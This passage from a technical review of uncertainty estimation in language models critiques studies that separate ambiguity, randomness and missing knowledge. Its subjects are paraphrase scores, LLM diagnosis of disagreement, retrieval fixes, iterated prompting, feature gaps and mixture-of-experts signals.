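Low-rank adapters don't always make ensemble members too similar, however. On a dataset of skin lesion images, *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) found more diversity among 16 LoRA members than in a conventional ensemble. Training details seem to matter more than the use of adapters, but results from image classification may not carry over to trivia questions.

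Taking one greedy answer from each adapter also hides smaller disagreements. If five adapters give "John Astin" probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, they differ a lot in confidence, but all five give the same answer and the score is zero. The probabilities themselves are easier to compare on multiple-choice questions, which have only a few options. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) uses such questions to study an ensemble built on Mistral 7B.

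So the chance-level result is weak evidence about whether knowledge uncertainty predicts errors. It would help to know how often the adapters disagreed, and whether they disagreed more about facts the base model had not learned.

### Problems with the grading

On GSM8K, the scores range from slightly useful to worse than guessing. Taparia and colleagues suggest that reasoning errors come mostly from confident but incorrect reasoning, which would leave little disagreement to measure. But the calibration errors point to a problem with the grading.

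To compute the expected calibration error, the researchers first convert each entropy into a predicted probability that the answer is wrong. For Llama's wording score, this error is 0.926. The score's AUROC of 0.518 means it barely separates right from wrong answers, so the failure rate should be similar in every bin. An average gap of 0.926 is therefore possible only if at least about 93% of the answers were marked wrong, or if at least about 93% were marked right while almost all were predicted to be wrong.

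Neither possibility fits what other researchers have measured. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta's Llama Team, 2024) reports 84.5% accuracy on GSM8K for the 8B model (the updated 3.1 version, with eight worked examples in the prompt). That is too low for the second possibility and far from the first. It is more likely that almost every answer was marked wrong, since a grading error could easily cause this.

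Gemma's wording score has a calibration error of 0.920, while Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the instruction-tuned 27B model 95.9% accuracy without worked examples. The grading may be wrong, but it could also be right if the entropies were near their maximum on almost every question, perhaps because the grouping step treated differently worded solutions as different answers. Either fault would undermine the AUROC of 0.334. Kang and colleagues got 0.699 for semantic entropy on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, compared with 0.533 here, which is another reason to doubt these results.

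The paper defines a correct answer in two ways. The main text uses the Rouge-L threshold of 0.3. The appendix instead uses a separate language model to judge whether the answer and the reference entail each other, which should prevent "John Cassidy" from being accepted as a match for "John Astin".

Both rules can reject a correct answer because it is longer than the reference. If the reference is "Paris" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris", only one of the six words matches and the Rouge-L score is 0.286, just below the threshold. A 100-word solution to a mathematics problem that ends in the right number would score about 0.02 against that number alone. It would probably fail the entailment test too, because a bare number doesn't entail the steps of the solution. If the code compared whole solutions with bare numbers, this could explain the GSM8K results.

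The choice of grading rule can matter as much as the choice of uncertainty score. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared the same Rouge-L threshold of 0.3 with human judgments of 200 answers. The threshold's agreement score was only 0.142, compared with 0.723 for a language model judge. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary answers. But on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, switching from Rouge-L to the language model judge raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.769 to 0.832, more than twice the gap between the wording and sampling scores for Llama in Taparia's experiment. The gap for Gemma is larger and harder to attribute to grading alone.

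Liang and colleagues note that uncertainty papers often leave their definition of correctness implicit and then compare results obtained under different definitions.

The cell in the grid with the lowest uncertainty has a failure rate of 0.17 but a calibration error of 0.635, which is puzzling because its questions should have had the lowest predicted failure rates. If low entropy meant a predicted failure rate of zero, the error would be 0.17. For the error to reach 0.635, the predictions must have averaged at least 0.465 however the answers were binned, and about 0.8 if they all fell in one bin.

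Taparia and colleagues interpret the result as showing that the model is underconfident when it should be most certain, although the figure's caption refers to overconfidence. The model didn't state any confidence in this experiment. The predictions were converted from the entropies, using what the appendix describes only as "a monotonic normalization". This conversion seems a more likely source of the problem than the model.

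### Does rewording reveal ambiguity?

A good paraphrase of an ambiguous question is just as ambiguous. For example, the paraphrase "Who was the voice of the snake in The Jungle Book?" doesn't specify the 1967 or the 2016 film. If the model answers "Scarlett Johansson" to this and every other paraphrase, the wording score is zero, although clarification ensembling could still detect the ambiguity.

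The wording score may still be higher on average for ambiguous questions, because a small change in phrasing could make the model switch from one film to the other. Taparia and colleagues did not test this. Neither TriviaQA nor GSM8K labels its questions as ambiguous or clear, so the experiments can show that the score predicts errors but not that it measures ambiguity.

If a paraphrase changes the question, for example by adding "in the 2016 film", the new answer wrongly counts as evidence of sensitivity to wording. The test may also miss real sensitivity if the paraphrases are almost identical. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) lists both as limitations of its method. Paraphrasing also slowed the method, which took 23 to 83 times as long with six versions of each question as with one.

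A method called SPUQ tries to limit changes of meaning by giving less weight to paraphrases that are less similar to the original. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as

confidence = Σ s(y₀, yᵢ) s(x₀, xᵢ) / Σ s(x₀, xᵢ)

where x₀ and y₀ are the original question and answer, xᵢ and yᵢ are a paraphrase and its answer, and s measures similarity. This should help with paraphrases that wander off topic. It may do little about an added date, which barely changes the sentence but can change the answer completely.

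### The same spread under a different name

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, also reword questions and compare the answers, but they call the resulting spread epistemic and the variation between repeated answers to one wording aleatoric. They argue that a model that understands a question should give the same distribution of answers however the question is worded. If the distribution changes, they take the model to have learned to respond to particular strings of words instead of their meaning.

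Unlike Taparia's scores, these two components are guaranteed to add up to the total. The method turns each answer into a vector, placing answers with similar meanings close together. It then splits the total variance of the vectors into the average variance among answers to the same wording and the variance between the average vectors for different wordings.

Suppose Astin is coded as 0 and Cassidy as 1. One wording produces three Astins and one Cassidy, and another produces one Astin and three Cassidys. The variance within each wording is 0.1875, and the variance between their averages, 0.25 and 0.75, is 0.0625. The total variance is 0.25, and wording accounts for a quarter of it.

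Some of that quarter could be due to chance, since small samples from the same distribution rarely have identical averages. Cox and colleagues estimate that if wording had no effect on a model, the wording share would still be about one divided by the number of answers per wording. With four answers per wording, that is also a quarter, so this example would not be evidence that the model is sensitive to wording.

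Their experiments test paraphrasing more fairly by fixing the number of answers and varying how many wordings they come from. The table gives AUROC for GPT-3.5 with 12 answers per question, on 1,000 questions from each dataset.

| Dataset and score | 1 wording, 12 answers | 4 wordings, 3 answers each | 6 wordings, 2 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, semantic entropy | 0.801 | 0.831 | 0.820 |
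| TriviaQA, total variance | 0.835 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Natural Questions, semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| Natural Questions, total variance | 0.692 | 0.711 | 0.720 |

Spreading the answers over several wordings helps in every row, usually by two to four points, so Gemma's good result with paraphrases probably isn't peculiar to Taparia's set-up. But splitting the variance adds almost nothing. With four wordings on TriviaQA, the AUROC is 0.874 for the total variance, 0.869 for the part within wordings and 0.870 for the part between them. Each part detects errors about as well as the total, so there is little reason to think the two parts identify different causes of error.

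Cox and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. For the base model on TriviaQA, using six wordings instead of one raised the AUROC of total variance only slightly, from 0.875 to 0.881. For the chat model, it rose from 0.792 to 0.836. With two wordings and six answers each, wording accounted for 38% of the chat model's variance and 34% of the base model's. The expected share for a model unaffected by wording was 17%.

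They suggest that training a model to follow human preferences concentrates its answers and makes them more dependent on phrasing. If so, repeated sampling would miss much of a chat model's uncertainty, and paraphrasing would recover some of it. This might help explain why the wording score beat the sampling score for Gemma, but checking it would require comparing base and chat models, which Taparia's experiment doesn't do.

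### Different labels, different fixes

One of Cox and colleagues' examples is the question "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?", to which the correct answer is Henry Campbell-Bannerman. Suppose a model gives that answer to three of five paraphrases and "H. H. Asquith" to the other two.

Under Taparia's scheme, this spread signals ambiguity, so the system should ask the user to clarify, but the question is already clear. If the spread is labeled epistemic instead, the suggested fix is to look up the answer or improve the model, and looking it up would work here. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* also treats sensitivity to small prompt changes as epistemic.

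Cox and colleagues propose a third response, sampling answers across paraphrases and pooling them. In their tests, this improved the detection of wrong answers without reducing accuracy. The system still needs a way to correct the answers it flags as possibly wrong.

For the Jungle Book question, the epistemic label could be misleading. If the model names Holloway for some paraphrases and Johansson for others, pooling the answers favours the film that comes up more often. Retrieval might find both films but wouldn't show which one the user meant, which the system could find out by asking.

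Taparia and colleagues did not test whether using their scores to choose a fix repairs more errors, and they did not compare clarification, retrieval and changes to sampling across a set of failures.

To find out what a high wording score means, one could clarify the question first, then paraphrase each clarified version. If the model names Holloway for every paraphrase about the 1967 film and Johansson for every paraphrase about the 2016 film, the original spread came from ambiguity. If the answers still vary between paraphrases that specify the same film, asking the user which film they meant would not have solved the problem.

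## Reading the cause from disagreement among answers

Researchers can examine how a model's answers to a question disagree, without clarifying or rewording the question. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) have a second language model read the answers and name the cause of the uncertainty.

One of their examples is "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Some answers name Robert Borden and add that he served until July. Others name Arthur Meighen and add that he took office in July. Both are correct, so the disagreement comes from the ambiguous phrase "in 1920", not from missing knowledge.

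### The procedure

1. The model under test answers each question ten times, and the researchers compute the entropy of the distinct answers.
2. They keep only questions with an entropy above 0.89.
3. A second model, usually OpenAI's o1-mini, reads the question and all ten answers. It attributes the disagreement to an unclear question, missing knowledge or both.
4. If knowledge is missing, a further prompt asks the second model for the one specific concept that would settle the disagreement.

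The prompts attribute the answers to a fictional person named Tom, because earlier work suggested that models judge other people's answers more reliably than their own.

The entropies are in bits (base-2 logarithms), so an even two-way split scores 1 instead of the 0.69 that natural logarithms would give. The cut-off keeps a six-to-four split (0.97) and drops a seven-to-three split (0.88). It also drops confident errors, like Gemma's answer about Walter Matthau's first film, so they never reach the second model.

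In another example, a multiple-choice question asks for the sequence of energy changes in a battery-powered flashlight. Five answers start with electrical energy and five with chemical energy. The second model's diagnosis, that some answers leave out the chemical energy stored in the battery, is more useful than "missing knowledge" alone.

Other published examples are less convincing. One question asks whether slope measures the difference in elevation from top to base of a penny, a tower, a pyramid or a box. Six answers were the tower and four were the pyramid, and o1-mini attributed the split to an ambiguous question. But one of the tower answers includes the false claim that a pyramid has no continuous incline, and another wrongly describes a pyramid's faces as right-angled, so missing knowledge explains the split at least as well.

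When asked who played Tony in the British sitcom Only Fools and Horses, Llama 3 8B named five different actors in ten answers. None was Philip Pope, who played the singer Tony Angelino. The second model labelled the cause "both", partly on the grounds that the series has no prominent character called Tony. Judging whether a question has several readings often requires knowledge of the subject, and the second model may have lacked the same knowledge as Llama 3 8B.

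### Testing the labels with clarification

The true causes are unknown, so Nan and colleagues tested the labels indirectly. They clarified every high-uncertainty question, sampled ten new answers to each and measured how far the entropy fell. If the labels are right, entropy should fall most where the second model labeled ambiguity as the cause.

The test used 2,002 questions from AmbigQA and 500 from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice elementary science questions. The table gives the average fall in uncertainty for each label. In the last two rows, Llama 3 8B both answered the questions and diagnosed the disagreement.

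| Dataset | Answering model | Diagnosing model | Ambiguous | Both | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | Llama 3 8B | o1-mini | 37.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
| AmbigQA | GPT-3.5 | o1-mini | 42.1% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| OpenBookQA | Llama 3 8B | o1-mini | 67.1% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
| OpenBookQA | GPT-3.5 | o1-mini | 27.7% | 23.8% | 23.7% |
| AmbigQA | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 27.7% | 22.9% | 21.4% |
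| OpenBookQA | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 67.7% | 63.6% | 46.7% |

The order is the same in every row, which would be surprising if the labels were arbitrary. It also holds when a small model diagnoses its own answers, so the result doesn't depend on having a stronger model.

But clarification also reduced uncertainty in the cases labelled as missing knowledge, by 65% to 86% as much as in the ambiguous cases, depending on the row. The label is therefore a better guide to how much clarification helps than to whether it helps. Clarification also left considerable uncertainty in the cases it was supposed to fix. For Llama on AmbigQA, the ambiguous questions still averaged 1.18 bits afterwards, high enough to pass the original filter again.

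Some of the fall would have happened without any clarification. The researchers picked questions with high measured uncertainty, and a measurement based on ten answers varies by chance. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. About a third of all sets of ten answers would split evenly enough to pass the filter, and those sets would average 0.98 bits. New sets of ten answers to the same question would average 0.80 bits, which is 18% lower.

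This effect should be smaller for Llama on AmbigQA, where the average started near 1.9 bits, well above the cut-off. It could matter more on OpenBookQA, where Llama's missing-knowledge cases started at 1.06 bits. Sampling answers to each unchanged question a second time would have measured the effect.

### What the clarifications may contain

The prompt for writing clarifications, printed in the appendix, raises further doubts because it tells the model to return a question unchanged if it is already clear. For those questions, the second measurement only repeats the first, so any fall is due to chance.

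The diagnosis and the clarifying model, which is probably o1-mini again, may also tend to pick out the same questions as ambiguous. The model would then rewrite a larger share of the questions labelled ambiguous than of the others, and the larger fall could be due only to more of those questions receiving extra information.

The prompt also invites "explanations grounded in real-world facts", which could give away the answer. For example, "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920, after Robert Borden resigned in July?" removes the ambiguity but also rules out Borden, one of the two candidates. Such a hint would reduce uncertainty even if the model had simply confused two names. The appendix includes no clarified questions, so it is unclear how common these hints were.

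The clarifier also has to choose an interpretation of the question without asking the user, so it can make all ten answers agree on Meighen when the user meant Borden. This would count as a success because the test measured entropy, not accuracy.

### Do the ten answers help with the diagnosis?

A question like "Who played Tony?" looks underspecified even without the answers, so the second model might be relying mostly on the wording and making little use of the disagreement. Nan and colleagues could have tested this by showing the model only the questions, but they report no such run.

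Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, made a similar comparison with six models. For each AmbigQA question, a model could answer, abstain or ask for clarification. It received only the question in one condition, and the question plus ten of its own answers in the other. It was prompted to ask for clarification if the answers reflected different readings of the question, and to abstain if they contained inconsistent facts.

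The models got worse at identifying ambiguous questions in four of six cases when they saw their answers along with the question. The share of questions Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to clarify that were ambiguous fell from 76.7% to 63.9%. For Qwen3 14B, it fell from 69.0% to 61.3%. A little over half of all the questions were ambiguous, so the two lower shares were not far above chance.

Seeing their own answers did help the models recognise which questions they could handle. When Qwen3 14B saw only the question, its ordinary replies were right on 45.2% of the questions it chose to answer directly. When it also saw its ten answers, that figure was 68.5%. So the disagreement was useful for spotting likely errors but much less useful for finding their cause.

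Baan and colleagues also found that models sometimes attributed their own mistakes to ambiguity that didn't exist. When the ten answers named different actors for one film role, a model might assume the film had several adaptations when it had none. Answers that stated their context, such as "in the US" or "in Canada", generally led to useful clarifying questions. Each answer in the Canada example also states its context, by mentioning July. These models read their own answers with their reasoning modes off, so o1-mini, which reasons before it replies, may do better.

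Models tend to name ambiguity as the cause of their uncertainty even when they see no sampled answers. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) built 650 cases in which the cause was known. In most of the ambiguous cases, a model failed on the vague question but succeeded when given the clarification. The unambiguous cases either lacked a needed document or were too hard for the model even with the right documents.

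Six models identified the cause correctly in 41% to 55% of cases, compared with 38% for always choosing ambiguity. GPT-4o identified 76% of the ambiguous cases but only 19% of those with a missing document. Its accuracy rose to 61% when it first wrote a follow-up question and then checked whether that question had a single factual answer.

The content of a disagreement can still improve error detection slightly. *DiscoUQ* (Jiang, 2026) had a model rate how five answers differed, such as whether the minority cited new evidence. A simple classifier trained on these ratings had an average AUROC of 0.802 for predicting whether the majority was right, compared with 0.770 for counting votes.

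### Supplying the missing knowledge

The second half of the diagnosis is the name of a missing concept. Nan and colleagues tested this part on physics and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult benchmark with ten options per question. They used the concept as a web search query, put the resulting passage before the question and sampled ten new answers. In an appendix, they repeated the test with passages that o1-mini wrote from the concept's name alone.

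The table gives accuracy on the high-uncertainty questions. The last two columns compare the gains, in percentage points, from the two kinds of passage.

| Subject | Answering model | Before | After web passage | Gain, web passage | Gain, o1-mini passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Llama 3 8B | 28.3% | 34.8% | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Physics | GPT-3.5 | 39.4% | 43.5% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Physics | GPT-4o | 29.6% | 72.2% | 42.6 | 14.3 |
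| Physics | o1-mini | 50.0% | 70.8% | 20.8 | not tested |
| Chemistry | Llama 3 8B | 30.8% | 35.9% | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Chemistry | GPT-3.5 | 41.7% | 50.0% | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Chemistry | GPT-4o | 37.0% | 74.1% | 37.0 | 0.4 |
| Chemistry | o1-mini | 52.2% | 56.5% | 4.3 | not tested |

GPT-4o starts with lower accuracy than GPT-3.5 in both subjects, probably because a stronger model is unsure only about harder questions. Each row therefore covers a different set of questions, and some sets seem to be very small. The percentages for GPT-4o in physics are consistent with a set of 54 questions, with 16 correct before and 39 after. Those for o1-mini in chemistry are consistent with 23 questions, which would make the gain one more correct answer.

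GPT-4o's gains are too large for resampling to explain, but they depend heavily on where the passages came from. In chemistry, the gain almost vanished when passages written by o1-mini replaced those from the web, although the method for naming the missing concept was the same. Naming the right concept is evidently not enough for a large improvement. The web passages may have been fuller or more accurate, or some of them may have contained the answer.

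### Errors that survived

To see why passages often failed, the researchers inspected 20 high-uncertainty questions from each subject. The model still got 12 of the physics questions and 11 of the chemistry questions wrong. The researchers attributed these errors mostly to faulty logic and mistakes in multi-step calculations.

One question asks for the pH after mixing 50 mL of 0.0025 M hydrobromic acid with 50 mL of 0.0023 M potassium hydroxide. The acid supplies 0.000125 moles of hydrogen ions and the base neutralises 0.000115 of them. That leaves 0.00001 moles in 0.1 litres, a concentration of 0.0001 M and a pH of 4. Many of the answers have a number of moles 100 times too large, which gives a pH of 2.

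The second model labelled the gap "Stoichiometric Calculations in Acid-Base Reactions", and the passage explained how to convert volumes to moles. Four of the ten answers gave a pH of 2 before the passage was added, and six did afterwards. None gave 4 either time. The entropy fell from 1.85 to 1.57 bits because more of the answers agreed on a wrong value, so a test that measured only uncertainty would have recorded an improvement.

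In a physics example, the error may be in the passage itself. The question is which wavelength a 500 nm film of oil on water reflects most strongly. Light reflecting off the top of the oil shifts by half a wavelength, while light reflecting off the water below does not. The correct condition is therefore 2nt = (m + ½)λ, where n is the oil's refractive index, t its thickness, m a whole number and λ the wavelength. With n = 1.5 and m = 2, this gives 600 nm.

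The passage mentions the shift but then states the rule for strong reflection as 2nt = mλ, which gives 750 or 500 nm. The new answers were spread as widely as the old ones. Two were 600 nm and two were 650 nm, and the researchers recorded 650 nm as the final answer.

### Did the passages reveal the answers?

The printed examples contain no direct leaks. In one chemistry case, the method worked as intended. The passage gave a procedure for working out how an atom's orbitals combine, the model applied it, and the number of correct answers rose from three to eight.

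A question about the distance to the Andromeda Galaxy is more puzzling. Five answers gave 2.1 million light years, three gave the correct 2.5 million and two gave 1.7 million. The passage lists methods for measuring astronomical distances but doesn't give Andromeda's distance, yet all ten new answers were correct.

Some of the answers choosing 2.1 million also mention 2.5 million as the modern estimate, so the model evidently had that figure already. Half of the new answers justify 2.5 million by applying Hubble's law to Andromeda's redshift, which can't work because the galaxy is moving towards us. The passage seems to have made the model more likely to choose a number it already had, without adding to its knowledge of the distance.

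Four examples can't rule out leaks in the rest. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a search agent came across the question together with its answer for 42 of 544 medical questions from MMLU, the benchmark that MMLU-Pro extends. But that agent could search repeatedly using details of the question, while a single search for "thin-film interference principles" is less likely to find an answer key. Llama's small gains are also evidence against widespread leaks, since even a weak model should be able to copy an answer from a passage easily.

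The experiment also lacked a comparison with untargeted passages. Extra text can change a model's answers even when it is irrelevant. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) found that irrelevant context lowered average accuracy only slightly but changed the leading candidate answers in about half of cases. *URAG* (2026) reports that adding random documents made no difference on one task but sharply reduced accuracy on two others. Testing GPT-4o with a passage of similar length on another physics topic would show how much of its gain came from the diagnosis.

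### Crossing the fixes with the labels

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use a biomarker to choose a treatment. *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* (Antoniou, Kolamunnage-Dona and Jorgensen, 2017) distinguishes prognostic markers, which predict how a disease will progress, from predictive markers, which predict the response to a particular treatment. Researchers can't tell whether a marker is prognostic or predictive from a trial that gives everyone the same drug.

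The clarification test has this weakness, because every question received the same fix. The label "ambiguous" may pick out questions whose uncertainty is easy to reduce, and a retrieved passage might have worked just as well on them. The knowledge test doesn't rule this out, because it used different questions, measured accuracy as well as entropy, and provided no passages for questions labelled ambiguous.

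A better experiment would follow what Antoniou and colleagues call a marker-stratified design. The researchers would first label each question, then randomly assign questions within each label to one of four conditions:

- ten new answers with no other change
- a clarification from a simulated user who has a fixed reading in mind
- a passage on the concept that the diagnosis named
- a passage of the same length on a different concept.

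For each condition, they would record how often the final answer was right under the intended reading. The table shows three possible outcomes, using invented figures, and omits the untargeted passages.

| Outcome | Label | New answers only | Clarification | Targeted passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each label has its own best fix | Ambiguous | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| | Missing knowledge | 20% | 25% | 55% |
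| Ambiguous cases are easier to fix | Ambiguous | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| | Missing knowledge | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Clarification depends on the label, but passages are always better | Ambiguous | 20% | 50% | 55% |
| | Missing knowledge | 20% | 25% | 55% |

Clarification works better on the ambiguous cases in all three outcomes, so an experiment like the one Nan and colleagues ran could not tell the outcomes apart. An experiment that could would test the interaction, which is the advantage of clarification over adding a passage among ambiguous cases minus the same advantage among missing-knowledge cases. The interaction is 50 points in the first outcome, zero in the second and 25 in the third. Even in the third outcome, adding a passage to every question would repair more errors than choosing the repair by label.

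The result can also depend on the scale. *Corticosteroids in septic shock*, a medical paper on choosing treatments, makes this point about interactions in general. In the clarification test with GPT-3.5 on OpenBookQA, uncertainty fell 12% more for cases labelled "both" (0.322 bits) than for missing knowledge (0.288 bits). As shares of the starting uncertainty, the falls were almost identical, at 23.8% and 23.7%. Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

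Measuring an interaction takes many questions. With success rates near 50%, the margin of error is about ±20 points with 100 questions in each of the four groups, and about ±10 with 400 in each. But a language model, unlike a patient, can retry a question unaffected by its earlier attempt, so researchers could try every fix on every question and compare the results directly. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026), which tests when to retrieve, does part of this by running every question with and without retrieval. It also includes a control that retrieves for the same number of questions, chosen arbitrarily.

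The same experiment could check whether reading the ten answers is worthwhile. The second model would label every question twice, once from the wording alone and once from the wording and the answers. The researchers would then compare how well each set of labels predicts the best fix.

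## Measuring what the model does not know

Knowledge uncertainty is the hardest component to isolate. Researchers can clarify a question to remove its ambiguity and use greedy decoding to remove the randomness of sampling. But a model's knowledge is spread across billions of fixed weights, so they can't easily add or remove one fact to see how the answers change. Most methods measure a proxy instead.

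### One set of weights

The classical definition of knowledge uncertainty is the disagreement term from deep ensembles, I(Y; θ), where θ stands for the parameters of one plausible model. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) defines this uncertainty using the posterior, a distribution over parameters that gives more weight to those that explain the data better.

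A deployed chatbot has only one θ, which *The Origins of Stochasticity* describes as a single draw from the possible weights. The disagreement term measures differences between models, so with only one model it is zero for every question. All the uncertainty is then in the average entropy, which the classical scheme calls aleatoric.

Suppose a model names each of the four Beatles a quarter of the time, both when told "Name a member of the Beatles" and when asked "Which Beatle wrote Octopus's Garden?" In both cases the entropy is log 4, or 1.39, and the disagreement term is zero. The model's answers to the request vary because it knows four correct ones. Its answers to the question vary because it doesn't know that Ringo Starr wrote the song, and three-quarters of them are wrong.

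More models would help measure ignorance only if ignorance made them disagree. The disagreement term would be 1.39 if four models were each certain of a different Beatle, but zero again if all four gave each name a 25% chance. In the second case, their shared ignorance would count as aleatoric uncertainty. The fine-tuned adapters that Taparia and colleagues compared probably agreed too often to show much about whether adding models helps.

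### Iterated prompting

Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, test whether a model lacks the knowledge to answer a question by putting its earlier answers into the prompt. If the model has learned that Ringo Starr wrote "Octopus's Garden", including George Harrison as a possible answer should make little difference. If it hasn't, the suggestion may change its answer.

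*Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts the method to computer programs, with these steps.

1. Sample several responses to the original prompt.
2. Append each response to the prompt and ask the model for more.
3. Use the model's token probabilities, adjusted for length, to compute how likely each response is after each of the others.
4. Group equivalent responses and compute the mutual information between earlier and later ones.

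Counting answers is not enough here, because the calculation needs the model's own probabilities. That rules out systems that hide them.

The justification assumes that the correct distribution of answers, P, stays the same whatever answer came before. Write Q for the model's joint distribution over two successive answers, and Q₁ and Q₂ for its distributions over each one separately. Then

KL(Q ‖ P × P) = I(Y₁; Y₂) + KL(Q₁ ‖ P) + KL(Q₂ ‖ P)

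KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. The mutual information on the right is therefore a lower bound on the model's distance from the truth, and we can compute it without knowing the truth. A high score guarantees that the model is far from the truth, but the model can also be far from the truth when the score is low.

The next table applies the two-answer version to the Beatles, with invented figures. In the first three rows, a single answer is equally likely to be any of the four names.

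| Effect of an earlier answer in the prompt | Mutual information |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The model repeats it 70% of the time and gives each other name 10% | 0.446 |
| The model never repeats it and picks evenly from the other three | 0.288 |
| None, because the model always gives the same wrong name | 0 |

The first row fits a model that has learned the names of all four Beatles, but also one whose guesses happen not to depend on the prompt. The third row could come from a model that has learned all four names and treats the second request as "name another". That model would score well above zero despite having no gap in its knowledge, because its answers violate the method's assumption of independence. The last row is a confident error, which both this method and semantic entropy miss.

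Yadkori and colleagues used the score to detect hallucinations, both on questions with one right answer and on questions with several. Including the second type improves on the usual test, because a score based on spread alone would flag correct answers to those questions. But they still tested the score against whether the answer was wrong. The code-generation paper likewise treats high mutual information as a stand-in for epistemic uncertainty and uses it to judge correctness.

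Jayasekera and colleagues use a similar idea for prompts that contain a small dataset of worked examples. They append further inputs, have the model generate the outputs, and measure the average uncertainty that remains about the original case. If the model behaves like a consistent Bayesian learner, this remaining uncertainty is at least as large as the true aleatoric part, so subtracting it from the total gives a lower bound on the epistemic part. They search for the inputs that make this bound as tight as possible.

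Language models don't behave that consistently by default. Their predictions can change when the examples appear in a different order, so the method shuffles the examples and averages the results. Some tests use synthetic data to compare the estimates with how a Bayesian model should behave, and others check whether the method can detect inputs unlike the examples. These tests come closer to testing a measure of missing knowledge, but only knowledge of a pattern in the prompt's examples. They give little evidence about whether the model learned a fact such as who wrote a song.

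### Feature gaps

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, study questions that come with a document containing the information needed to answer them. They define a model's total uncertainty about the next token as the cross-entropy between the true distribution P* and the model's distribution P, which splits into

−Σ P* log P = H(P*) + KL(P* ‖ P)

The aleatoric part is the entropy of the true distribution P*, and the epistemic part is the model's distance from P*. This definition needs only one set of weights. For the Octopus's Garden question, P* puts all its probability on Ringo Starr, so the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is log 4. For the request to name any Beatle, P* is even over the four, so the aleatoric part is log 4 and the epistemic part is zero. This is the distinction we want, but computing it requires P*, which nobody has.

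The method replaces P* in three stages. It first substitutes the same model given an ideal prompt. It then bounds the distance between the two models by

KL ≤ 2‖W‖ ‖h* − h‖

where h and h* are the final internal states of the actual and ideally prompted models, and W is the matrix that turns those states into token scores. Since h* is also unknown, the last stage assumes that three features account for most of the gap: relying on the document, understanding it, and honesty.

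The researchers find the direction in the model's internal states that corresponds to honesty by running the model with the instructions "be honest" and "be a liar" and extracting the main difference between the resulting states. For document use, they contrast an instruction to look at the context with one to use the model's own knowledge. For understanding, they compare the ordinary document with one that has the correct answer appended. They then use 256 labelled answers to choose which layer to read for each feature and how to weight the three features.

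The table gives AUROC averaged over three datasets of questions about scientific papers, Wikipedia passages and stories. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on the model's internal states, using the same number of labelled answers.

| Answering model | Feature gaps | Semantic entropy, 5 samples | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.758 | 0.695 | 0.717 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.708 | 0.712 | 0.712 |
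| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.734 | 0.672 | 0.734 |

Feature gaps beat semantic entropy in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and beat SAPLMA in five. They failed to beat semantic entropy only with Mistral on stories, where 13% of the inputs exceeded the model's maximum length. The method also needs no extra samples, so it is much faster than semantic entropy.

These tests measure how well the method predicts errors. Bakman and colleagues treat a feature's ability to predict correctness as evidence that it measures epistemic uncertainty, which assumes what they need to show. They also use the correctness labels to choose the layers and weights, so the final score is a trained error detector with a theoretical motivation. The theory constrains the score only loosely, because a quantity can be far below its upper bound and need not change when the bound does.

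The ideal prompt is one fixed piece of text, chosen to work best on average over all inputs. If neither the weights nor the document contains a fact, the model will usually lack it even with this prompt, and the gap may be small. The method is therefore better suited to detecting when a model fails to use available information than when the information is missing.

### Disagreement among experts

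Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token and adds up their weighted outputs. This looks a little like an ensemble inside one model. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, measure how far the chosen experts agree:

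similarity = Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢ gⱼ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the output of expert i and gᵢ is the router's weight on it. The cosine is 1 for outputs that point in the same direction and 0 for outputs at right angles, so low similarity counts as disagreement.

The experts are only loosely comparable to an ensemble. Each member of an ensemble is a complete model that learned the whole task, while experts learn together and can specialise, so their outputs may differ just because they have specialised. The score also depends on how the router weights the experts. Two experts with outputs at right angles have a similarity of 0.5 if the weights are equal and 0.82 if they are 0.9 and 0.1.

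Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that language models lack the posterior the classical definition requires. They call their signals empirical proxies and rely on earlier work in which disagreement among experts captured epistemic uncertainty in models that label the parts of an image.

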